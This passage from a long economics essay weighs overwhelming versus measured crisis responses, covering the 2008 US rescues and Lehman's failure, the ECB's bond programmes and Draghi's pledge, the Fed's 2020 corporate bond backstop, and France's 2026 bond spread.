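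Libor also had a weakness, because it recorded what banks said they would have to pay to borrow, not what they actually paid. When hardly anyone is making three-month loans, a bank's estimate may lag behind events. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel (2010), in *Comment on "Market Response to Policy Initiatives During the Global Financial Crisis"*, noted the concern that banks were manipulating their quotes but thought this had soon been fixed, and he approved of the measure. Ferguson and Johnson (2010) were much harsher, calling Taylor's evidence, and a similar argument by John Cochrane and Luigi Zingales, "breathtakingly thin" because it consisted mainly of variations on one chart.

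Even a perfect daily measure would not settle whether hesitation made the crisis worse. Lehman's failure damaged the Reserve Primary Fund. Its investors then alarmed those in other funds, and those funds stopped lending to banks. Such effects take days to reach the interbank market. The announcements of 19 September may also have held the spread down for a few days. If so, the later rise was partly Lehman's effect returning as hope in the plan faded.

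Share prices are also ambiguous evidence. If TARP itself had frightened investors, shares should have risen when the House rejected it. They fell 8.8 per cent, which suggests that investors wanted the money. But the fall also fits Taylor's argument, since the vote left investors even less sure what the government would do. Shares kept falling after the law passed, perhaps because the Treasury had still not explained how it would spend the money, or because the recession was getting worse.

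The spreads are evidence against the simplest account, in which the interbank market froze the day Lehman failed. They can't show how much of the blame belongs to the failure and how much to the plan that followed it. Both sides think investors suffered from not knowing which firms the government would save, but they disagree about the remedy. Taylor wants officials to announce rules beforehand and then follow them, and those rules could allow large rescues or very few. Supporters of overwhelming force want officials to be free to do whatever the crisis requires.

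### Single rescues and general programmes

Other countries faced similar choices in the same months, so researchers have more than one case to study. In *Market Response to Policy Initiatives during the Global Financial Crisis*, Aït-Sahalia, Andritzky and colleagues (2010) collected 196 front-page announcements from the United States, Britain, Japan, the European Central Bank and eight euro-area governments between June 2007 and March 2009. The researchers added up the changes in the dollar Libor–OIS spread from one day before each announcement to three days after it, then averaged the results for each type of policy.

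They called a rescue "ad hoc" if it saved a single bank before the country had adopted a general programme or set of principles for rescues. The table shows their estimates for the period after Lehman's failure.

| Announcement | Average change in the spread, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Interest-rate cut | Down 11 |
| Central bank loans in the country's own currency | Down 6½ |
| Public capital for banks | Down 3¾, not statistically significant |
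| Purchases of bad assets | Up, not statistically significant |
| Ad hoc rescue of one bank | Up 28¾ |

Doing nothing did not calm lenders either. During the first phase of the crisis, decisions to leave interest rates unchanged or raise them pushed the spread up by a small but statistically significant 1¾ basis points. After Lehman's failure, the spread rose by an average of about 25 basis points around such decisions, according to the researchers' charts. Their VoxEU summary, *Global financial crisis what policy responses do markets favour*, concluded that coordinated action had been far more effective than ad hoc policy.

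That conclusion supports the criticism of case-by-case rescues, but less strongly than it appears to from the figures. Governments rescue banks that are about to fail, so announcing a rescue also reveals that the bank is in trouble. In the researchers' estimates, rescues after Lehman's failure were followed by much larger rises in the spread than decisions to let banks fail. This is probably because rescues happened on the worst days, rather than because governments should have let the banks fail.

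The five days around AIG's rescue also include Lehman's bankruptcy and the run on the Reserve Primary Fund. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues usually dropped announcements that came within five days of a similar one, but they made exceptions for some packages, including those of 15–17 September 2008. They say their method can't establish cause and effect.

The 2010 version of the study found that public capital had only a small average effect, which could have been chance. In the abstract of the journal version, Ait-Sahalia, Andritzky and colleagues (2012) reported that capital programmes had been followed by the most significant fall in the spread. This fits the improvement in the United States after 14 October, but several European governments announced bank rescues in the same few days, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to any one programme.

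The study also compares general programmes with single rescues, not large interventions with small ones, and its results for guarantees best show why that distinction matters. Before Lehman failed, announcements of guarantees lowered the spread by about 11 basis points, mostly because of Britain's support for Northern Rock. Afterwards, the spread widened when governments guaranteed banks' debts, even though those guarantees were generally much bigger. Many of them were responses to Ireland's guarantee, and investors may have worried that money would flow to whichever country promised most. However, Aït-Sahalia and colleagues cite research by Panetta and others, who found that the cost of insuring banks' debts fell more when governments pledged more money.

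### Whether the Fed could have saved Lehman

In 2010, Bernanke told Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he could have saved Lehman only "by breaking the law". If the law did forbid a loan to Lehman, officials had no choice but to let it fail, and we can learn little from their decision about the merits of measured steps.

#### The Fed's account

Section 13(3) required a loan to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the lending regional Reserve Bank. Alvarez and colleagues, who were the chief lawyers of the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, argue that Congress had given the Fed power to lend, not to make gifts or provide capital. The Reserve Bank therefore needed good reason to believe that it would be repaid in full.

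Over the weekend before the bankruptcy, the British bank Barclays wanted to buy Lehman but could not guarantee its trading debts without a shareholder vote, which would take weeks. Until then, the Fed would have had to provide either an open-ended guarantee or a loan large enough to keep Lehman running. Other firms had examined Lehman's accounts that weekend and reported large hidden losses, so the lawyers doubted that its collateral would be enough. AIG, in contrast, could pledge shares in healthy insurance companies.

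#### Ball's calculation

Johns Hopkins economist Laurence Ball concluded in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016) that the Fed had the authority to save Lehman and that legal doubts were not why it held back. Lehman had reported assets of $600 billion and debts of $572 billion, but other firms thought it had overvalued about $60 billion of questionable assets by $15 billion to $30 billion. On those figures, its net worth was between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion, at prices the panic had already pushed down.

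Ball then estimated the most cash Lehman could have needed. About $115 billion of its debt was not due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded repayment at once, and Lehman couldn't sell anything, it would have had to borrow about $455 billion from the Fed. It could have offered $570 billion of assets as security, and those assets could have lost a fifth of their value before the Fed lost any money.

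He thought a more likely figure was $88 billion, enough to keep Lehman open for weeks or months. The firm had at least $131 billion of assets of the kinds the Fed already accepted as collateral from investment banks. Those assets could have lost about a third of their value and still covered an $88 billion loan.

The calculation works because the holders of the long-term debt would have been repaid last, so a loan can be safe for the Fed even if the borrower is insolvent. Swagel accepts that the Fed could in principle have lent against any assets Lehman had not already pledged. He says this would have concentrated the losses on the rest of the firm, though it might have allowed time for a more orderly closure.

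Ball also found no sign in the available records that officials had examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate, or that the law had stopped them from lending. On 23 September 2008, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare. On 7 October, he said for the first time that Lehman had lacked enough collateral. When the commission later asked him how large the shortfall was in dollars, he did not give a figure. He has since said he regrets not being more straightforward in his first account.

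Other decisions that weekend made it harder for Lehman to survive. The Fed would not let Lehman's London subsidiary borrow, though a week later it let the London subsidiaries of three other investment banks do so. Lehman's New York subsidiary could borrow, but only against assets it already held on Friday, so it could not gather collateral from the rest of the firm. Ball believes Paulson made the main decision, although the Treasury had no legal authority over the Fed's loans. Paulson had been criticised for the earlier rescues and said, "I can't be Mr. Bailout."

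Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* doubts that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed had authority to lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis. On the legal point, Ball notes in his study that section 13(3) did not require borrowers to be solvent in 2008. The disagreement about collateral is partly about what kind of help Lehman needed. The Fed's lawyers were thinking mainly of an unlimited guarantee until Barclays could complete its purchase, while Ball has in mind loans that the Fed could renew each day. His figures make a strong case that such loans were possible, but they can't show that Lehman's other creditors would have stayed, or what the firm's assets would have fetched if it had failed a few months later.

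The law was one reason American officials hesitated, but Ball's evidence suggests that letting Lehman fail was also partly a choice. Mishkin thinks the choice was defensible at the time because Lehman was widely known to be weak and had refused to raise more capital, and because letting it fail would warn other firms not to count on a rescue.

### Why the Treasury did not ask Congress sooner

After Bear Stearns nearly failed, Treasury officials wrote a memo on what they called "break the glass" options. It went through more than a dozen versions in March and April 2008. The government could buy or insure banks' bad assets, put capital into the banks, or refinance risky mortgages on a large scale. Officials expected American financial institutions to lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities, and had in mind a $500 billion fund.

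All four options needed a new law. Swagel says nobody at the Treasury could imagine Congress approving such a fund while the economy was still growing, and they thought it "doubly unimaginable" that Congress would approve one and leave it unused. Paulson and Bernanke would have had to say that the financial system was about to collapse, and by the time they could honestly say so, it might be too late to prevent it. Asking early and being refused would also have done harm, as the market's reaction on 29 September later showed.

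Politics affected the form of the rescue as well as its timing. Swagel says Paulson did intend to buy bad assets when he first went to Congress. But if he had wanted to put capital into banks from the start, House Republicans would have balked at letting the government buy much of the banking system, and Democrats would not have passed such an unpopular bill alone. Swagel advises academics who say the government should "force" banks to do something to name the section of American law that allows it.

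This account comes from a Treasury official writing two months after he left office, and he admits that it may look self-serving. Nobody asked Congress in April, so we can't be sure it would have refused. But Congress rejected the plan once even after Lehman had failed, and that rejection makes his judgement believable. It also weakens the simplest version of the argument for acting early, because American officials could not use overwhelming force until lawmakers had seen a disaster.

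#### The law after the crisis

Congress gave officials stronger powers during the crisis and then took several of them away, mainly in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. The table shows the main changes as Alvarez and colleagues described them in 2018.

| Power | During the crisis | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fed loans to a single firm outside banking | Allowed in emergencies, with satisfactory security | Banned; the Fed can lend only through programmes open to many firms, with the Treasury's approval |
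| Treasury guarantee for money market funds | Used in September 2008 | Banned by the law that created TARP |
| General FDIC guarantee of bank debts | Used in October 2008 | Requires approval from Congress |
| Treasury purchases of bank shares | Allowed from October 2008 | Expired in October 2010 |
| Closing a large failing firm outside banking | Only through the ordinary bankruptcy courts | A special procedure run by the government, with the financial industry bearing the cost |

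The Fed could not repeat its loans to Bear Stearns and AIG under these rules, but it can still support whole markets. It did so on a large scale in 2020, when its emergency programmes also lent to companies outside finance. Verret (2023) says the rules require penalty interest rates and good collateral and forbid loans to insolvent firms, and argues that some of the 2020 lending broke them. If he is right, legal limits may restrain officials less in the next emergency than their wording suggests.

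Alvarez and colleagues think emergency powers should be broad, because nobody can predict which part of the financial system will fail next. Taylor would probably worry that broad powers invite the improvised rescues he blames for the panic. The new closure procedure partly addresses both concerns, since it lets the government act on a single firm but requires it to warn creditors beforehand that it will close the firm, not save it. Creditors who expect losses would still have a reason to run.

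### What the rescue cost

The government put $204.9 billion into 707 banks through its main capital programme. By February 2020, it had recovered $226.8 billion from repayments, dividends, interest and sales, a cash profit of about $22 billion. The Fed also recovered its loans to Bear Stearns and AIG in full, with interest. Supporters of the rescue can fairly say that the government avoided the largest losses people feared in 2008.

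A cash profit doesn't mean the government got a fair deal when it took the risk. Suppose the Treasury pays $100 for a bank's shares that will bring in $120 if the crisis ends and $40 if it gets worse, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The shares are worth $80 on average, so the bank has received a $20 subsidy. If the crisis ends, the public accounts will still show a $20 profit. Economists who use fair-value accounting count the subsidy when the government buys the shares. They also allow for the extra return a private investor would want for taking a risk that tends to turn out badly when the rest of the economy is in trouble.

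In *Paulson's Gift* (2010), Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales used market prices around the October announcement to estimate that the rescue raised the value of claims on the largest banks by about $130 billion and cost taxpayers between $21 billion and $44 billion. They attributed the net gain of at least $86 billion mostly to the banks' lower risk of bankruptcy. Much of the benefit went to the banks' bondholders.

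*Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019), by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economist Deborah Lucas, estimates the fair-value cost of all the American rescues at about $500 billion, or 3.5 per cent of a year's GDP. Fannie and Freddie made up more than half of that. The estimate is consistent with the $22 billion profit because it covers the whole rescue and includes a charge for risk, while the profit counts the cash from a single programme.

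Fair-value estimates based on prices from the worst week of a panic may overstate the risk of the government's investment. Investors demand very high returns for taking risk when they think the system may collapse, but a successful rescue makes that collapse less likely. Neither method includes the risks that banks may take later because they expect another rescue, or the jobs and businesses that the rescue saved.

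### What earlier action might have changed

The formula for choosing between force and a measured first step includes the damage that delay adds, but nobody can observe that damage for the 2008 crisis. We can only compare what happened with what people think would have happened if the rescue had come earlier.

Ball suggests that a loan might have kept Lehman open until Barclays bought it, or let it close over six months instead of overnight. Mishkin thinks that a rescued Lehman might later have caused Barclays to fail, and that AIG would have had its losses anyway. The financial system was much more fragile than almost anyone realised, so some other failure might have started the panic. Both could be right, since saving Lehman could have made the turmoil in September less severe without preventing the crisis.

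A fund in April 2008 might have done more, because it could have put capital into banks before the run. But the Treasury had in mind a $500 billion fund, and by October officials thought even $700 billion would not buy enough of the banks' bad assets. The panic, which an early fund might have prevented, may have caused some of the extra damage. If most of it had other causes, the early fund would have been too small, and the Treasury would have had to ask Congress for more money after saying the first sum was enough.

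Saving Lehman might also have delayed the larger rescue. Congress agreed to spend $700 billion only after Lehman had failed, investors had run on money market funds and share prices had crashed. If the Fed had lent to Lehman in September, the Treasury might have faced weaker banks that winter and still had no power to give them capital.

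## Whether a credible promise can replace spending

A central bank can promise a very large sum without legislative approval, which the US Treasury needed in 2008, and sometimes it never has to spend the money. Paulson hoped he would never have to use his "bazooka", but the government had to use it within two months. Mario Draghi's pledge in July 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro was more successful. Italian and Spanish borrowing costs fell sharply, and the European Central Bank (ECB) never bought a bond under the programme that followed.

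### How fear of a euro exit could feed itself

A government that borrows in its own currency can, as a last resort, have its central bank create the money to repay. Italy and Spain gave up that option when they joined the euro. Lenders worried that the two countries might default, and also that they might leave the euro and convert their debts into a new currency worth less. Economists call the second danger redenomination risk.

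Suppose a safe one-year bond pays 2 per cent. Lenders think a country has a 15 per cent chance of leaving the euro within the year, and that its new currency would then be worth 30 per cent less than the euro. They need about 6.8 per cent interest on the country's one-year bonds to match the safe bond on average.

Suppose also that the country will certainly stay if it can borrow at less than 5 per cent. Above that rate, the budget cuts and recession needed to pay its lenders create a 15 per cent chance that it leaves. If lenders expect it to stay, they accept 2 per cent and it stays. If they fear it might leave, they ask for 6.8 per cent, which is high enough to create the risk they feared. The two outcomes differ only because lenders' expectations differ, as with the hypothetical bank and its 100 depositors.

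A central bank can promise to buy as many of the country's bonds as it takes to keep the interest rate below 5 per cent. That promise can rule out the bad outcome, as the $40 backstop did for the bank. But if the country would default even at 2 per cent, the central bank ends up owning its bonds and sharing the losses.

This kind of run is slower than a run on a bank. Suppose a country owes 120 per cent of its GDP and refinances a sixth of that each year. An extra 4.8 percentage points of interest costs it about 1 per cent of GDP in the first year and nearly 6 per cent a year once it has refinanced all its debt. European officials therefore had months to try one measure after another, whereas the Fed had only a weekend to deal with Lehman.

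### Three responses

The first big response came on the weekend of 8–9 May 2010, a week after the loans to Greece. European governments and the IMF announced that they could lend up to €750 billion to euro-area countries in trouble. A new fund guaranteed by euro-area governments would supply €440 billion, the European Commission €60 billion and the IMF up to €250 billion.

Whether the package was overwhelming depends on which countries investors were worried about. Greece, Ireland and Portugal had about €520 billion of government bonds outstanding in 2010, while Italy and Spain had about €2.1 trillion, so the package was very large for the first three but not for all five. It paid for much of Ireland's rescue that November and Portugal's the following May, but it did not stop the crisis from spreading to Italy and Spain.

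On 10 May 2010, the ECB also began buying government bonds under its Securities Markets Programme (SMP), without saying how much it would buy. It seems to have bought only Greek, Irish and Portuguese bonds at first, about €75 billion by July 2011. It added Italy and Spain that August, and its holdings peaked at €219.5 billion in February 2012. At the end of 2012, its Italian and Spanish holdings were each worth about 6 or 7 per cent of that country's outstanding bonds.

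The third response began on 26 July 2012, when Draghi said in a speech in London that the ECB would do whatever it took within its mandate, and added, "And believe me, it will be enough." He gave no details. On 2 August, he said the ECB might buy bonds, and on 6 September it published the terms of a programme called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT).

OMT had no preset limit, but the ECB would buy a country's bonds only if the country accepted "strict and effective" conditions, according to the ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012). The country had to agree a programme of reforms with the euro area's rescue funds. Draghi said the same day, in *Text of the speech by ECB President Mario Draghi*, that governments' adherence to their commitments was a necessary condition for the purchases. The ECB would concentrate on bonds with one to three years left to run,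 and it would rank equally with private bondholders if the country defaulted.

| | €750 billion package | SMP | OMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the money | Governments and the IMF | ECB | ECB |
| Size | Up to €750 billion | Not announced; peaked at €219.5 billion | No preset limit |
| What the country must do | Agree to a formal programme | No formal programme required | Agree to a formal programme with the rescue funds |
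| Used? | Partly | Yes | Never |

No country ever applied for OMT. *Whatever-It-Takes Policymaking during the Pandemic* (Dominguez and Foschi, 2024) calls the program an extreme example of a pure announcement effect.

### What happened to borrowing costs

The most direct evidence comes from event studies, which measure price changes around announcements, as Aït-Sahalia and colleagues did for 2008. In *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements*, Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014) added up the changes in bond yields over the two days around each of the three OMT dates. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it at the current price and holding it to maturity, so it shows roughly what the government would pay to borrow. Altavilla and Lenza worked at the ECB. The table gives their results in percentage points, with the same measure for the SMP.

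| | SMP announcements | OMT announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, two-year bonds | −1.62 | −1.99 |
| Spain, two-year bonds | −1.93 | −2.34 |
| Italy, ten-year bonds | −1.25 | −0.82 |
| Spain, ten-year bonds | −1.45 | −1.15 |

Other news could have moved yields on the same days. Controlling for 151 kinds of economic news, such as inflation figures and business surveys, reduced the OMT effect on two-year yields only slightly, to 1.75 percentage points in Italy and 2.09 in Spain.

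The length of the window makes a bigger difference. Over one day, two-year yields fell by only about 1 percentage point in Italy and 0.9 in Spain after the OMT announcements. Investors may have needed an extra day to work out what Draghi meant, particularly on 2 August, when he gave few details. But a longer window also includes more unrelated news. On 27 July, the day after the London speech, the German and French leaders jointly promised to do everything to protect the euro area. The two-day estimate includes the effect of that statement, though the statement may also have been one reason investors believed Draghi.

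*ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2018) found similar results. Two-year yields in Italy and Spain fell by about 200 basis points around the SMP announcements and by about as much around the OMT announcements. On these figures, the limited purchases had about as large an immediate effect as the unlimited promise.

That comparison overstates the SMP's effect, because the ECB launched it on the same weekend that governments announced the €750 billion package, and an event study can't separate the two. The SMP also worked partly as a promise. The ECB seems not to have bought Italian or Spanish bonds until August 2011, so any fall in those countries' yields in May 2010 came from the package or from hopes of later purchases.

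The difference between the two programmes is clearer in share prices. Across European Union markets, shares rose by about 13 per cent around the OMT announcements and 4 per cent around those for the SMP. Shares in companies outside finance rose too, so investors apparently expected OMT to help the wider economy and not only the banks that owned government bonds.

The ECB's three-year loans to banks show that spending more doesn't always move yields more. Banks borrowed just over €1 trillion in December 2011 and February 2012, about half of it to replace other ECB loans. Altavilla and colleagues found that two-year yields fell by only 0.23 percentage points in Italy and 0.57 in Spain around the announcements. However, the official aim was to get banks lending. Some of the effect may also have come before the announcements, because newspapers had already reported the plan.

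#### How much was fear of leaving the euro

The ECB said OMT's main purpose was to remove redenomination risk. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to measure how much of the fall in yields came from this by comparing different kinds of bonds. If Italy had left the euro, it would still have owed dollars on its dollar bonds issued under foreign law, so their yields reflect fear of default but not of a new currency. An Italian company's euro bonds under Italian law would have been converted to the new currency along with the government's, so subtracting the company's default risk from their yields leaves a measure of redenomination risk.

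The researchers attributed the rest to segmentation, meaning that some of the bonds' usual buyers had left the market or run short of funds. The ECB could raise prices in such a market by buying the bonds itself or by persuading investors that it would.

| | Default risk | Redenomination risk | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Spain | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| Portugal | 40% | 24% | 36% |

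These shares cover the SMP and OMT together. They suggest that fear of a new currency was a much smaller part of the problem than the ECB implied, but the method probably understates that fear's role. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that fear of redenomination raises yields, which makes default more likely, and the calculation counts that extra risk as default risk. A country with a weak new currency would also struggle to repay its dollar bonds. Fear of default can be self-fulfilling in the same way, so the argument for a large promise doesn't depend on the exact split.

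#### The effect on the wider economy

To estimate how lower yields affected output, Altavilla and colleagues put the falls of 1.75 and 2.09 points into a statistical model of the four largest euro-area economies. After three years, estimated output was 1.5 per cent higher in Italy and 2 per cent higher in Spain than it would have been without OMT, with about an 80 per cent chance in each country that the effect was positive. For Germany, the estimated gain was only 0.3 per cent, with a 60 per cent chance that the effect was positive.

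This was a scenario, not a measurement of what happened. It assumed that the fall in yields would last and that the economy would respond as it had in the past, though the crisis was far from normal. Italy's and Spain's economies shrank in 2013.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used market values to estimate that the SMP and OMT together brought benefits of around €1 trillion and cost taxpayers in the stronger countries at most €275 billion. They reached that upper limit by assuming that the rise in the price of the weaker countries' bonds reflected money investors expected those taxpayers to pay. Some of OMT's value came from the chance that it would cost cash, though it never did.

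### Why one effect lasted

Italian and Spanish two-year yields rose to about 7 per cent in the autumn of 2011, only a few months after the ECB started buying those countries' bonds. The yields kept falling after September 2012 and stayed low despite Italy's inconclusive election in February 2013 and the banking crisis in Cyprus a month later.

Size is the simplest explanation. Investors could see the ECB's weekly totals, and members of its governing council openly disagreed about the programme. Axel Weber, a German member of the council, had criticised the purchases from the start, and the ECB's German chief economist, Jürgen Stark, resigned in September 2011. Anyone buying an Italian bond had to wonder whether the ECB would still be buying a month later.

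The SMP could also make private bondholders worse off. When Greece restructured its debt in March 2012, private investors took large losses, while the ECB had already swapped its bonds for others that were exempt. Suppose a country owes 100 and can pay only 80. If everyone shares the loss, each bondholder loses 20 per cent. If the ECB owns 20 of the debt and is repaid in full, the other bondholders get 60 of the 80 they are owed, a loss of 25 per cent. Their loss grows as the ECB buys more. OMT removed this problem, at least on paper, by putting the ECB on equal terms with private investors.

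OMT's conditions may have helped too. In August 2011, the ECB asked Italy for reforms in a private letter, and Italy's government weakened some of its plans once its yields had fallen. Under OMT, a country would have to sign an agreement first, and the ECB could stop buying if the country broke it. This made the programme easier for German politicians to accept. Jens Weidmann, the head of Germany's central bank, voted against it, but Chancellor Angela Merkel's government supported Draghi.

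#### The June summit

Before Draghi spoke, European leaders had already agreed, at a summit on 28–29 June 2012, to create a single supervisor for euro-area banks. Once it existed, the rescue fund would be able to put capital into banks directly, so a country like Spain would not have to add to its own debt to rescue them. This addressed one cause of the crisis, which was that weak banks and weak governments were weakening each other further.

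Bruegel's *The bond market consequences of Mr Draghi* compared yields three days before and after each event that summer. The summit and Draghi's speech both noticeably lowered short-term Italian and Spanish yields. The terms published in September had the clearest effect, lowering short-term and long-term yields, particularly Spain's.

The summit did not calm investors for long. Spain's ten-year yield was above 7 per cent again within about ten days, and its two-year yield was close to that level just before Draghi's speech. The summit is therefore unlikely to explain the whole recovery, but it may have made Draghi's promise possible. He praised the summit in his speech, and OMT depended on a rescue fund that governments had to finance. Germany's constitutional court cleared the way for that fund on 12 September, six days after the ECB published OMT's terms.

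Spain was also dealing with its banks' losses by then. In June, euro-area governments had offered up to €100 billion to help, and Spain eventually used about €41 billion, after outside consultants had examined the banks' loans. So even the strongest example of a promise working also involved spending on the underlying losses. The evidence suggests that Draghi's pledge stopped the panic when earlier measures had not, but it can't show that the pledge would have worked without those measures.

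### March 2020 and the price of a promise

The pandemic provides a second test, with better data. In March 2020, investors sold almost every kind of asset, and companies' borrowing costs jumped. On 23 March, the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time. The market value of those bonds rose by between $500 billion and $1 trillion, yet the Fed bought less than $15 billion of them.

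Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2025), in *Whatever It Takes?*, think investors were mostly responding to what the Fed would do if things got worse. They found that markets expected five times more support for prices in bad conditions than in the middle case. Another reading is that each dollar of purchases had a very large effect.

#### Reading the promise from option prices

A put option lets its owner sell an asset at an agreed price, so it pays off when the market price falls below that price. A call option lets its owner buy at an agreed price, so it pays off when the market price rises above it. If investors expect the Fed to step in only during a crash, puts that pay off only in a crash should lose value, while calls that pay off only in a strong market should hardly change in value.

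Options with many different agreed prices show how likely investors think each future price is, although these probabilities also reflect how much investors dislike losses. In an earlier version of the study, Haddad and colleagues (2023) compared the probabilities for three months ahead just before and just after the announcement. They assumed the Fed would not help so much that a bad outcome ended up better than a good one.

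Suppose the price of a bond fund is 100. Before the announcement, options imply a one in twenty chance that it will fall below 70, and afterwards a one in twenty chance that it will fall below 94.5. If the announcement hasn't changed the order of outcomes from worst to best, the outcome that would have been 70 is now 94.5, so the expected help in that case is 35 per cent.

Haddad and colleagues found that figure for a case in which prices would otherwise have fallen by 30 per cent. Where prices would otherwise have risen by 10 per cent, the expected support was only 1 per cent. Across all cases, at least half of the recovery came from support that the Fed would give only if conditions were bad.

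If each dollar of purchases always moves prices by the same amount, these figures imply that investors expected the Fed to buy about 30 times as much after a 30 per cent fall as in the case that occurred. The Fed actually bought just under $15 billion, so that would be roughly $450 billion. It could have bought that much, since the limit it set in April for its corporate bond programmes was $750 billion.

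People can easily misjudge a policy if they count only the money spent. Suppose a central bank announces purchases of $10 billion, and investors expect it to buy another $50 billion if prices crash. If crash outcomes account for 15 per cent of the asset's current price, the promise adds 75 per cent to the effect of the announced purchases. An economist who divides the price rise by $10 billion will therefore overestimate the effect of each dollar by 75 per cent.

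#### Other explanations

Haddad and colleagues doubt that the announcement simply made investors more willing to take risks, because shares and riskier corporate bonds, which should have been at least as sensitive to such a change, did not react. A small, fixed programme could explain the results only if each dollar of purchases moved bond values by more than $200 in some cases. Purchases might have a much larger effect in a crash, but $200 is far more than other studies have found.

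Haddad and colleagues found a similar pattern in other interventions, including the ECB's between 2010 and 2012 and the American bank rescue of 2008. If they are right, investors took many programmes with limited budgets as a promise of more help, much as they expected a series of rate rises from the Fed in 2004. That weakens the contrast between overwhelming force and measured steps.

Dominguez and Foschi tested whether leaving the amount open still helps. They looked at announcements by 22 central banks between March 2020 and December 2021, and used press releases, press conferences and news reports to decide which investors saw as open-ended. A central bank's first open-ended announcement lowered ten-year government bond yields by 25 basis points more, on average, than an announcement with a stated limit. Later open-ended announcements added little, probably because investors already expected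 them.

As with the rescues of 2008, the largest promises tend to come on the worst days, so the researchers tried to match announcements made in similar conditions and allowed for what other countries were doing. But they sorted the announcements by how journalists described them. Journalists may be more likely to describe a policy as "whatever it takes" after it has moved the market, which would make open-ended promises look more effective.

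The effect on prices may also be hard to reverse. After the Fed's programme ended, corporate borrowing costs stayed unusually low compared with other measures of companies' risk. Haddad and colleagues think investors still expected the Fed to return in the next crisis, and warn that this expectation could lead companies and their lenders to take more risk.

### Promises that fail, and promises that cost

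Sweden's central bank made an equally dramatic commitment in 1992 and failed to keep it. It had fixed the krona's value against a group of European currencies, and investors were betting that it would have to let the krona fall. On 16 September, the bank raised the rate at which banks could borrow overnight to 500 per cent a year.

That comes to nearly 10 per cent a week. Somebody who borrowed kronor for a week and changed them into German marks would lose money unless the krona fell by more than that. The bets stopped for a while, and the bank lowered the rate. When the selling resumed in November, the bank gave up and let the krona float on the 19th.

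An interest rate of 500 per cent did more harm to Sweden the longer it lasted. The country was already in a banking crisis, and no government could have let households and firms pay anything near that rate for long, so investors only had to wait. Like Mexico and Korea, Sweden needed foreign currency that it couldn't print. The ECB needed only euros to buy euro bonds, though it still risked losses and inflation. The Swedish government's guarantee of bank debts, given eight days after the rate rise, did hold.

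#### The challenge in court

Draghi pledged to act "within our mandate", but some Germans thought he had already gone beyond it. European Union treaties forbid the ECB to finance governments. In early 2014, Germany's constitutional court said OMT probably broke that rule, but asked the European Court of Justice for a ruling before deciding. The European court approved the programme in June 2015.

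The German court accepted this a year later, but only on conditions. One was that the ECB must limit the volume of purchases from the outset, although it need not announce the limit. This meant that the programme, which had been presented as unlimited, was limited at least for Germany's central bank. The case had little visible effect on Italian and Spanish yields, which were much lower by then. The ECB might have had more trouble if the challenge had reached a ruling in August 2012.

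#### Loans to failing companies

OMT also helped banks in Italy, Spain and other troubled countries, which owned many of the bonds that rose in price. Viral Acharya and colleagues found in a 2019 article that banks that gained more also lent more. But much of the new lending went to weak companies that already owed the banks money, often at interest rates below those of the safest borrowers. Such lending was most common at banks that were still short of capital.

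Companies that got more credit mostly saved the cash or paid other debts, and did not hire or invest more. Healthy companies did worse in industries with many of these weak borrowers, much as they had in Japan. This supports the economists who want officials to deal with bank losses first. Draghi's pledge gave the banks time and some extra capital, but it didn't make anyone examine their loans. Governments and supervisors are more to blame for that than the pledge, because they could have used the time better.

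### The successor tool and France

In July 2022, as rising interest rates pushed up Italy's borrowing costs, the ECB created another programme, the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI). The ECB's *The Transmission Protection Instrument* (2022) presents it as a way to ensure that interest-rate decisions affect all euro-area countries smoothly. Like OMT, the TPI has no preset limit on purchases. But it covers bonds with one to ten years left to run, and a country doesn't need a formal rescue programme to qualify.

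To qualify for the ECB's support, as the Bundesbank's *Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI)* explains, a country must meet four criteria meant to show that its budget and economic policies are sound. The ECB must also judge that the country's borrowing costs have risen for reasons other than its own economic situation. Under the TPI, the ECB therefore promises to stop only panics that it judges unjustified.

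France tested that distinction in the autumn of 2026. The spread between French and German ten-year yields rose from 92 basis points at the ECB's September meeting to 167 in late October, according to EconoTimes' *French Bond Premium Over Germany Reaches 167 Basis Points Before ECB Decision* (2026). It had passed 150 at the start of October, the highest since 2012. Yang Chen of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that the TPI had never been used and that France would struggle to qualify, because investors were reacting to a real budget deficit and political deadlock. France planned to cut its deficit only from 5.4 to 5 per cent of GDP.

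The ECB had another reason to hold back. Inflation in the euro area was 3.8 per cent in September, and the bank had raised interest rates twice since June. Buying bonds would have worked against those increases.

French and European officials both said they did not want to use the programme. On 6 October, Finance Minister Roland Lescure said the turmoil was not yet serious enough to consider it (trend, *Frankreich derzeit kein Fall für ein EZB-Notprogramm*, 2026). On 14 October, finews' *The ECB Does Not Want to Help France* (2026) reported that Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, did not want to intervene either. Later that month, she said the first steps had to come from Paris (Euronews, *Could France's bond turmoil force the ECB's hand?*, 2026). In mid-November, the ECB still thought the French spread reflected how investors saw the risk, according to a Dow Jones report (Bentzien,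 2026).

Some investors and economists think the ECB would intervene. Robin Brooks, an economist and a fierce critic of the ECB, expects it to do so if the crisis gets bad enough, and to invent another programme if France can't qualify for this one (*How the ECB Will Help France*, 2026). He thinks the expectation of ECB help caused the trouble. In *The Debt Crisis in France* (2026), he argues that if the ECB had not held down Spanish and Italian yields in 2022, a crisis there would have frightened France into controlling its budget.

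Nobody can test what France would have done. But if most investors had been as sure of a rescue as Brooks, they would have had less reason to demand an extra 1.67 percentage points to lend to France. The TPI may have kept the spread from rising further, but it still let investors charge more for a risk they thought was real, as its conditions were supposed to allow.

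## Crises in which limited action was enough

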